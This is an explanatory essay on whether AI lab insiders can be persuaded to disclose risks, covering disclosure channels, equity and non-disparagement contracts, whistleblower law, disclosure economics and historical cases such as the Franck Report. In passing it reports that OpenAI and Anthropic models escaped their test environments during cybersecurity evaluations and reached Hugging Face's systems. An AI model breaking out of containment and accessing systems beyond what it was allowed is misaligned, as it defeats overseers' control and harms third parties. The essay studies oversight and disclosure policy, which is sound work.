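# Whether scientists and AI developers can be persuaded to speak openly about the risks of the systems they build

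## What it means to speak openly about AI risks

People speak openly about AI risks when they tell others what they know or believe about the dangers of an AI system that they helped build or that their employer built. They may tell a manager, a regulator, a journalist or the public. Most of the discussion concerns frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable models. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or executive who knows unpublished facts about such a company's systems.

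In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) warned of deeper inequality, manipulation, misinformation and the loss of control over autonomous systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. They also wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Lawrence Lessig, the group's pro bono lawyer, called employees "an important line of safety defense", Time reported.

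The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. That is a reason to want insiders to speak, though they do not know everything. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology or its harms. They wanted organisations independent of the developer to test models as well.

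### Four ways to speak

An employee who worries about a model can report the concern through an internal channel, such as a hotline or a line to the board. This protects the company's secrets and reputation, but the employee risks retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or exclusion from later jobs. Only the managers or directors who receive the report learn of the concern, and they may have made the decision the employee objects to.

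Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues think this uncertainty itself discourages people still at the company from speaking up.

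An employee can report a concern to an outside authority, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. The company may then face an inquiry, and the employee may face a claim for breach of contract on top of the other forms of retaliation. How much the public learns depends on the authority. A confidential report to an agency may never be published, whereas anyone can read the written testimony that Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, gave to the US Senate. Saunders told senators about resigning after losing faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. Saunders asked for independent oversight and for rules requiring companies to be transparent.

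A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, whether inside or outside the organisation.

An individual who speaks publicly reaches users, legislators, rival companies and anyone who might want to exploit a weakness, all at once. Most of the negative consequences fall on the speaker, and some people reduce them by withholding their names. Of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter, five still worked at a frontier AI company, and four of those five signed anonymously. Most of the former employees gave their names.

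A company can also publish what it knows, usually in system cards and risk reports, which describe a model's tests, dangers and safeguards, and occasionally in announcements after an incident. No employee has to risk a job, but the company and its shareholders may face lost business, legal exposure or help to competitors. The company also decides, subject to any legal requirements, what to disclose and when. Bommasani and colleagues observed that most shared information about developers' practices comes from what developers choose to disclose, and that employees supply it only in exceptional circumstances.

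These acts can follow one another. The signers of the 2024 letter accepted that, where an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation exists, an employee should use it first. If there was no such process, or it had failed, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public. The order matters to companies because they have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and to employees because each wider disclosure tends to have worse consequences for them.

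### General warnings and specific disclosures

The content of a statement matters as much as its audience. A general warning is a public statement that a technology is dangerous, and it reveals no unpublished facts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Readers learned who was willing to hold that view in public, which was worth knowing, but they learned nothing about any model.

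A specific disclosure is the release of an unpublished fact about a particular system, test, incident or decision. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that one of its models had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic made a similar announcement, and the two came about a week apart. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

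Others can act on a fact of this kind. Hugging Face can examine its own records, rival developers can test their models for the same behaviour, and a legislator can ask why the test environment failed. A general warning may change opinion, and perhaps policy, but it gives nobody anything to check. It is also easier to make, because it breaks no duty of confidence and may even help the business. The Associated Press noted that sceptics have long suspected companies of stressing the threat from AI partly to make their products seem all-powerful. A company's willingness to issue general warnings is therefore weak evidence that it will be candid about its own systems.

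Not every unpublished fact should be made public immediately. Bommasani and colleagues say that companies can describe general risks without harming security, but that details of a specific vulnerability should go first to the people who can fix it. Someone who delays publication for that reason is not hiding the flaw in the ordinary sense.

Some statements fall near the boundary. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, or research on making AI systems behave as intended, at Anthropic. In September 2026 he publicly agreed with a departing colleague's warning and added that Anthropic had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Outsiders learn something about one company from the remark, so it is more informative than a sentence about humanity's priorities. It is still closer to a general warning, because it identifies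 no system, test or incident.

### Equity pay and restrictive contracts

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, most commonly staying for a set time. Equity vests when the employee has earned it. Employees who leave normally keep their vested equity and give up the rest, so a displeased employer should not be able to take vested equity away.

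OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on staff in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards. It had 110 staff on average, so this came to about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 each. Helena Ward calculated in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) that the shares underlying employees' options and stock units had a gross value of $232.5 billion at that price. The average across about 5,300 employees was $43.9 million.

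Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, described employees as sitting on a windfall of this size, which overstates what they had in hand. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't show how the holdings are distributed among employees, so hardly anyone may hold an amount near the average. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, before tax. The calculation also includes roughly 1.03 billion restricted stock units that had not yet met their service condition. At $83 each, these come to about $85 billion, more than a third of the total, and an employee who resigns in protest may forfeit some of them.

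Even vested shares are hard to turn into money while a company is private. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic arranged sales at which current and former staff could cash out. OpenAI completed at least eight in five years, and its employees received more than $9 billion. Between sales, employees of a private company may owe tax on shares they cannot sell to pay it. The company also keeps some hold over people who have left, because they depend on it for the chance to sell. A stock market listing loosens that hold, but it also gives employees a share price that bad news can lower.

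Contracts restrict speech more directly. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information. Someone bound only by this kind of agreement can usually still give a general warning, which contains nothing confidential, but a specific disclosure would probably break the contract. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts, so it can also rule out a general warning that includes such criticism.

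Bullock and Arnold write that both kinds of agreement are common in the technology industry, and that companies often word them so broadly that they appear to forbid even reports to the government. A court might decline to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can still deter someone who would have won. The pressure is greatest where a company ties the agreement to equity. OpenAI did this until 2024, when it apologised for exit agreements that put departing employees' vested equity at risk and promised not to enforce them.

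### When the danger is legal

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against people who report wrongdoing. Many of these laws, across sectors and countries, define wrongdoing as a violation of law. This works fairly well for fraud, where an employee can point to a rule and an agency exists to enforce it. But the signers of the 2024 letter objected that many of the risks they worried about "are not yet regulated".

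Bullock and Arnold illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary company whose new model beats every competitor. A routine internal test shows that users could, with a little effort, get round the model's restrictions and have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. An enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits after a disaster, but before one it is very uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who took the results in confidence to a government agency might therefore have had no remedy if the company fired them, at least under the law as it stood when Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025.

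A company can also break its own rules without breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model without following the procedure in its published safety policy. An employee who notices this has found something that clearly matters to the public but may not be illegal. The problem is worse in a fast-moving industry, because technology can change before courts settle what is lawful. Bullock and Arnold cite the file-sharing service Napster, founded in 1999. By the time courts had decided whether its practices were lawful, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and their legal position stayed in dispute until the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005.

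By August 2026, California protected some reports of catastrophic risk, but Sayidali and colleagues still found protection under US law patchy. They considered a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the escape into Hugging Face's systems and told a government body, and concluded that nobody could be sure the law would have protected that person.

Lawmakers could instead protect reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. US federal employees already have this protection when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and railroad workers have it when they report hazardous safety conditions. The main objection is that a loose standard would let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold take this objection seriously and favour limits on what an employee may report and to whom. A standard that covers only specific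 dangers reported to officials or within the company would suit an employee who has a test result, but it would probably exclude one who fears a speculative future harm, and anyone who goes to the press.

### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, general warnings from inside the industry were common. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight. But specific disclosures remained few, and companies controlled most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced their models' escapes from testing. Outsiders who wanted to know how a model had behaved in a particular test still depended largely on what its developer chose to publish.

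Three kinds of evidence bear on whether this could change. Economic theory describes the conditions under which a person or firm with bad news does better by keeping quiet, though not how often those conditions hold. The history of scientists and engineers who warned about their own work provides detailed evidence of motives and consequences. That sample is skewed because people who stayed silent seldom left a record of it. Company archives help correct for this because researchers can compare what a firm knew with what it told the public, but they mostly come from firms that were taken to court.

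Surveys and experiments can separate causes of silence, such as fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone will act, but the participants rarely have a career at stake. Field data on rewards, legal protection and reporting systems come from people whose careers were at stake, though in industries with more settled rules than AI has. The record of AI employees and AI companies is the most direct evidence and also the thinnest, with a handful of recent cases and often only one side's account of them. Statutes establish what protection an employee can claim, while surveys and field data are a better guide to whether employees trust that protection enough to use it.

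## Why people who know of a risk may stay silent: the theory

Economists and sociologists have several models of why people with bad news keep it to themselves. In these models, people compare what they would gain by speaking with what they would lose, and silence is often better for them, even if they are neither cowardly nor dishonest. The models leave out a lot, but they help to identify which changes in pay, law or procedure could alter the decision.

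### One employee's decision

An employee of a frontier AI company who has seen an alarming test result that the company has not published can speak about it or stay silent. Speaking is sure to bring some harm, *c*, in lawyers' fees and lost sleep. It also carries a chance *r* of retaliation, which would do further harm *L*. But it has a chance *p* of getting the danger fixed, an outcome the employee values at *V*. The employee speaks if *pV* is greater than *rL* + *c*.

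Suppose that *c* is $100,000 and that retaliation would cost the employee $3 million in unvested equity and $1 million in later earnings, so *L* is $4 million. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers a rough guide to *r*. It drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of them, a range that reflects gaps in the record. Retaliation probably helps to make a case famous, so the rate may be lower for ordinary reports, but this example uses 60 per cent. The expected cost of speaking is then $2.5 million, and if *p* is 2 per cent, the employee speaks only if *V* is above $125 million.

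A figure that large makes sense only if it reflects how much the employee values other people's safety. If the employee values each life saved at $10 million, they would have to expect the flaw to kill about 13 people to reach that figure. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Loss from retaliation | Chance that speaking works | Employee speaks if *V* exceeds |
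|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | $4 million | 2% | $125 million |
| No unvested equity | 60% | $1 million | 2% | $35 million |
| $30 million of unvested equity | 60% | $31 million | 2% | $935 million |
| Strong legal protection | 10% | $4 million | 2% | $25 million |
| A listener who may well act | 60% | $4 million | 20% | $12.5 million |
| A listener who almost never acts | 60% | $4 million | 0.2% | $1,250 million |

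For most employees, the decision to speak depends most on the chance that speaking will work. Doubling that chance has the same effect as halving the total loss they expect from speaking, but the chance also has the widest plausible range of any factor, from almost zero to more than half, depending on who is listening. Equity matters about as much for early employees with very large unvested holdings. Strong legal protection helps a great deal, but it can't make a report worthwhile if everyone expects a manager to ignore it.

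A specific disclosure usually has a higher *p* than a general warning, but also a higher *L*, because it may lead to a lawsuit for breach of contract. If ten people have seen the same test result, each may expect another to report it, and any one person's report would make less difference. A danger that is widely discussed inside a company may therefore go unreported.

Conscience is hard to fit into this calculation. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87 per cent of their whistleblowers had moral reasons for reporting, while money was a factor in 27 per cent of cases. Their sample contains only people who spoke, and such people have an interest in looking principled, although Beri and Baker checked other people's accounts and left a motive blank when they were unsure. Some people feel bound to speak even when they expect to fail. Adding a term for the guilt of staying silent, which counts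 even when *p* is zero, would account for them, but the model could then explain any decision after the event. It can make predictions only if someone measures conscience separately.

Loyal employees may also stay silent because they think speaking out would do harm. If they believe their company is more careful than its rivals, they may think a public disclosure would make the world less safe by shifting customers or influence to a less careful company. Protection against retaliation would not change their minds.

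### Waiting for others to speak

The chance of retaliation depends partly on how many colleagues also speak, because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than a hundred. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied decisions that depend on how many others act. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the paper also covers strikes, where one would expect teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

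Granovetter's crowd example can be applied to 100 worried employees. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one employee at each. The employee with threshold 0 would speak first, then the employee with threshold 1 would follow, and so on until all 100 had spoken. But if the employee with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to follow a single colleague, and 99 employees would stay silent after the first one spoke.

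Let *F*(*s*) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *s*. If a share *s* has spoken, *F*(*s*) will have spoken at the next step, and the process stops when *F*(*s*) equals *s*. The average threshold in the two groups is almost the same, yet one produces a mass protest and the other a lone dissenter. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. A manager who sees a single employee object therefore cannot conclude that the rest are content.

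Real groups are probably less fragile than this example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to gaps in the distribution. Someone who usually waits for two colleagues may occasionally follow one, which is enough to restart the chain.

Employees also have to guess at each other's thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran, who studied the East European revolutions of 1989, used the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private one. Suppose that 70 of 100 employees are worried and each would say so if 20 others did. Because all of them keep quiet, each concludes that few others are worried and stays silent. On this account, dissent can appear suddenly in a company that seemed united, and outsiders will find it hard to predict.

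People who learn that others are worried may still stay silent. Suppose that Ana and Ben will each speak only if the other does, and a colleague privately tells each of them that the other is worried. Ana doesn't know whether Ben has been told about her. He may still expect to be speaking alone, so she can't count on him. If the colleague tells them both together, that doubt disappears. Their worry is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A company can create common knowledge among its staff by announcing survey results to everyone at once, but not by sending them only to the board.

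Organisers can get round a missing threshold by collecting names in secret and publishing them only when there are enough. Suppose the organisers in the group where the chain broke after one person promise to publish a letter only if 50 people sign. Fifty employees have thresholds of 49 or less, and each of them can sign knowing that at least 49 others will appear alongside. Once the letter is published with 50 names, the employee with threshold 50 signs, then the one with threshold 51, and so on until all 100 have signed. This works only if employees trust the organisers to keep the list secret if the letter fails.

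This reasoning applies much better to general warnings than to specific disclosures. Thousands of employees can share an opinion about AI, but perhaps five have seen a given test result, so they have no crowd to join. Granovetter's model also doesn't explain where people's thresholds come from, and because nobody can observe thresholds directly, it is easy to choose a set that fits whatever happened.

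### When a company's silence gives it away

A company faces a different problem, because outsiders can draw conclusions from what it leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who may hold back facts about a product but cannot lie about them, perhaps because the law forbids it or a demonstration would expose the lie. A sensible buyer assumes whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman reached essentially the same result at about the same time.

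Suppose four companies have each measured the risk of their model on a scale from 1, the mildest, to 4. Outsiders know that the four levels are equally common, and they assume that any silent company has the average risk of the silent ones, which is 2.5 if all four stay silent. The companies at levels 1 and 2 would look better by publishing, so they publish. The average for the silent companies rises to 3.5, and now the company at level 3 publishes as well. Only the company at level 4 stays silent, so outsiders can infer its risk level.

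This result depends on strong assumptions. If they held for AI companies, the public would need no disclosure law and no whistleblowers. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the managers have any.

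Suppose that half the companies have never tested their models and cannot prove it. Their average risk is 2.5. An outsider can't tell whether a silent company never tested or tested and disliked the result. If the tested companies at levels 3 and 4 stay silent, two-thirds of all silent companies are untested, and the average risk among the silent is about 2.83. A company at level 3 therefore stays silent because it looks safer that way, and a company at level 4 gains even more from silence. Companies at levels 1 and 2 still publish their results.

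More testing helps, up to a point. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states that, in general, a single speaker's silence is more likely to mean concealment when the speaker is more likely to be informed. In the example, companies at level 3 publish again once fewer than a third of companies are untested. Companies at level 4, the worst result, still don't publish, because they can pass as untested as long as any untested companies remain.

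Outsiders know that frontier AI companies test their models before release. They are much less likely to know whether a company ran a particular test, or ran it on a model that was never released. The theory therefore predicts that companies will publish reassuring results and omit awkward ones that nobody suspects exist. It also suggests a remedy short of publishing everything, which is to give outsiders a list of the tests a company ran, so that a missing result becomes suspicious again.

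A cost of publishing can stop unravelling even when everyone has tested. Smith sets out the standard version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, lecture notes from Stanford University. Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as 0.6 extra points of risk would, through lawsuits or help to competitors. Companies at level 1 publish, and then those at level 2. A company at level 3 would end up at 3.6 by publishing, slightly worse than the 3.5 that outsiders assume for silent companies, so it stays quiet, as do companies at level 4.

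These simple models predict too little disclosure of bad news. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine them by giving each company its own private cost of disclosure, and treat an uninformed company as one whose cost is infinite. They estimated the model on managers' earnings forecasts and found that managers disclosed plenty of bad news, which the classical models would rule out. Smith suggests that managers may do so because they want a reputation for candour or fear litigation if they delay. Those reasons are weaker in AI, because investors see a company's real earnings within months, whereas a danger found in a private test may not come to light for years, if ever.

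### Warnings that help a rival

An AI company may keep quiet about a risk because of what its competitors would learn from a warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but competitors could also infer that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the way Anthropic presented the model "fear-based marketing".

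In Ding's model, a laboratory has solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. If it does, defenders fix the problem, but a rival also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival treats a warning as a sign that it may be falling behind. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses most when a rival speeds up, so it withholds findings more often than a laboratory without such a lead.

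Ding gives an example with invented numbers. Among laboratories that have found a danger, 18 per cent of the advanced ones and 28 per cent of the others publish a warning, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises the shares that publish to 33 and 50 per cent, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes slightly more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Without any outside reward, warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a laboratory that would suffer in the accident speaks only when the benefit of the fix outweighs the harm from the race that the warning provokes.

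A confidential channel to the defenders works better. With the smaller reward, adding one cuts the rival's chance of speeding up after a public warning from 61 to 8 per cent. Of the advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding, 31 per cent now report it, either publicly or confidentially. How far this applies to real companies is uncertain. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. The model also assumes that the confidential channel never leaks and that the defenders can act without the public knowing.

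### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that requiring companies to publish whatever they find, so that they can't hide bad results, also gives them less reason to look.

The earlier example had four risk levels, and half the companies were untested. If a company earns $10 million minus $1 million for each point of risk that customers perceive, and disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests will publish a result of 1 or 2 and earn $9 million or $8 million. If the result is 3 or 4, it stays silent, customers assume a risk of 2.83, and it earns about $7.17 million. A company that tests earns about $7.83 million on average, compared with $7.17 million for one that never tested, so a test is worth about $670,000 to the company.

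If disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests earns $9 million, $8 million, $7 million or $6 million, which averages $7.5 million. A company that doesn't test also earns $7.5 million, because customers can conclude that it isn't hiding a bad result. The test is therefore worth nothing, and any company that has to pay for one will skip it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value because a company that knows its risk can set a better price, but it is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure.

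They conclude that either rule can be better for society. However, the benefit they find in voluntary disclosure arises when some companies that would otherwise not have tested discover that their product is safe and tell customers, who then buy it. Where the main worry is a rare catastrophe, this good news is worth less, and the bad results that companies hide under a voluntary rule matter more.

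The theoretical model also omits some reasons AI developers have to test their systems. They need to know what a system can do in order to sell it, and they can fix the faults they find. The theory applies best to tests with no commercial use, such as checking whether a system would help someone build a weapon. A developer might quietly avoid those tests if it had to publish every result.

A government could require developers to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if regulators could control testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. For instance, US rules require mattress manufacturers to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A list of compulsory AI tests could have similar gaps, particularly for abilities nobody had thought of when it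 was written.

If a company is liable for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, customers need not care about the risk and the company gains nothing by hiding it. It may even want to reveal bad news so that customers take precautions. This works only if the company can pay, and no AI developer could compensate everyone after a large enough disaster.

Evidence from medical devices suggests that forced disclosure can have a different side effect, which is to reduce innovation. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption and released 6 million previously withheld reports of adverse events. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 per cent. The fall came mainly from companies reacting to news about their competitors' products, and much less from losing the ability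 to hide problems with their own, so it isn't good evidence for Polinsky and Shavell's mechanism. The fall may also be partly welcome if companies were abandoning unsafe designs.

### When a costless warning is informative

Unravelling requires evidence that outsiders can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models that assume such evidence, in which people can withhold information but not lie, with the approach Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel pioneered in 1982. In their approach, the speaker can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. A leaked test report is closer to checkable evidence, while a chief executive's remark that AI could be catastrophic is close to cheap talk.

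Cheap talk can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that these ranges widen as the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's.

Suppose that a danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants a response that matches the danger, and the speaker, who knows the danger, always wants one 10 points stronger. If the public believed exact figures, the speaker would add 10 to each, and the public would stop believing them. The speaker can still credibly send one of two messages, "below 30" or "above 30", and the public responds with 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the speaker wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, and so has no reason to prefer one message. The speaker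 prefers "below 30" at any lower danger and "above 30" at any higher one, and so has no reason to lie. If the speaker wanted a response only 2 points stronger than the public did, up to five different messages could be credible. If the gap were 25 points or more, no message would be informative, and the public should ignore the speaker.

The direction of the bias also matters. A speaker who wants a response 10 points weaker than the public does will sound the alarm only when the danger is above 70. An alarming statement from someone who prefers to play down the danger is therefore much more informative than the same words from an alarmist. Outsiders can't be sure which way AI companies are biased. Fear of AI may bring regulation, which most companies would find costly, or it may attract investors who want a share in something powerful. Until the public knows which effect a company expects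 to be larger, it will struggle to interpret the company's general warnings.

A warning is more credible when it puts the speaker's job at risk. In the starting case of the table above, an employee speaks only if the flaw seems likely to kill at least 13 people, so anyone who understands the employee's position can tell from a warning that the employee thinks the flaw is at least that dangerous. With strong legal protection, the threshold falls to about three. Protection should therefore lead to more warnings, but each would be weaker evidence of how worried the speaker is. Listeners would have to rely more on documents and less on the risk the speaker took.

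This theory assumes that speakers care only about the response. Many people dislike lying, and scientists in particular have reputations to protect, so real warnings are probably more honest than the theory implies.

### Leaving or speaking up

An unhappy employee can also resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving an organisation that has gone wrong) from voice (trying to change it). People tend to use voice less when exit is easy. The Nigerian railway, one of his examples, stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to them.

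The same can happen in a laboratory. Suppose that in the group of 100 employees whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, the one with threshold 0 quietly resigns and joins a competitor. Nobody is left who will speak first, so the other 99 never speak. The people who care most about safety are likely to be among the first to leave, and AI researchers can usually find another job quickly. So a company may lose its internal critics without ever having to answer them.

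Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice a chance to work. Beri and Baker found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample first reported inside the organisation, but more than 80 per cent made their last report outside it. This is consistent with people trying to repair an organisation before turning against it. Loyalty can also keep people in an organisation too long. Hirschman observed that when an organisation can do great public harm, its members may persuade themselves that they must stay to prevent something worse, and that this belief grows stronger as the organisation deteriorates. A safety researcher at an AI company could reason this way for years.

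An employee's threat to resign strengthens voice if managers would miss that employee. Unvested equity makes the threat less believable, since both sides know how much money the employee would lose by leaving. Resigning and then speaking publicly combines exit with voice, and a non-disparagement agreement is a way to prevent that. Hirschman's scheme doesn't predict which course a given employee will take, and it barely covers what happens to their information after they leave. Someone who leaves can describe the systems they worked on, but within a few months the company may be training a model they have never seen.

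## Scientists and engineers who warned about their own work

Some of the best-known warnings about technology in the twentieth century came from people who had helped build it. Enough letters, memos and testimony survive from five cases between 1945 and 1986 to trace what these people knew, whom they told, what held them back, what they lost by speaking and what changed afterwards.

### The atomic bomb

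In early 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago knew that the United States would soon have an atomic bomb. Their laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build one. The physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven there, and in *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote that they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome that lead once the bomb had been revealed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

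The committee feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away. Franck left the report with an assistant. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, later described the feeling of being surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

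The message that did reach Washington was distorted. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the report accepted possible use of the bomb on Japan under certain conditions, such as approval by the United Nations and the American public. But Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, favoured prompt use, and he wrote in his covering note that the report called for outlawing any use of the bomb in war. An adviser then repeated the error to Stimson. The government also had contrary advice from scientists at least as eminent. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), Compton, Lawrence and others reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another, but said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

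Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the Manhattan Project, tried to reach the president directly. Albert Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction to Franklin Roosevelt, who died before they could meet. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, refused to pass a memorandum from Szilard to the new president, Harry Truman. Szilard then circulated a petition, and seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated 17 July. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. Even if Japan did refuse, the petition asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before using the bomb.

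Szilard gave Compton a signed copy in a sealed envelope, meant only for people authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves kept it for about a week before sending it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Kirstein recounts that officials there decided that forwarding it would serve "no useful purpose". Truman never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

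Secrecy had also limited the number of signatures. Groves let workers know only what their jobs required, so many did not know they were building a bomb. At the project's Tennessee site, military authorities stopped the petition because it implied that a usable weapon existed. In Granovetter's terms, secrecy made it hard for worried people to find out how many others they could join.

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the bomb was assembled, left an unusual record of his decision to stay silent. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that he had "decided to do nothing". He doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and thought that using the bomb in combat might convince people that the next war would be fatal. He also thought that scientists had no special right to decide how to use the bomb just because they had helped to build it. Years later,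 Teller told an interviewer that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had talked him out of circulating Szilard's petition, and that he was ashamed of having given in. The two accounts are compatible, but reading only one would give a misleading picture of why he kept quiet.

Szilard assured colleagues in the petition's cover letter of July 4, 1945, that they could speak without risking life or liberty, although they might displease the people in charge. On the same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him two years earlier. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces their exchange, in which Cherwell replied that Szilard had been discreet "to the point of brusqueness". Groves never found grounds for a charge.

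Szilard's reputation protected him better than it protected the junior signers of his petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) states that few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get security clearance, while others objected to the work. Officials compiled lists that classed signers as important or not important and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein found continuing surveillance but no evidence of a purge. The lists alone cannot show whether officials retaliated, because people had many reasons to leave a wartime laboratory in 1945 and 1946.

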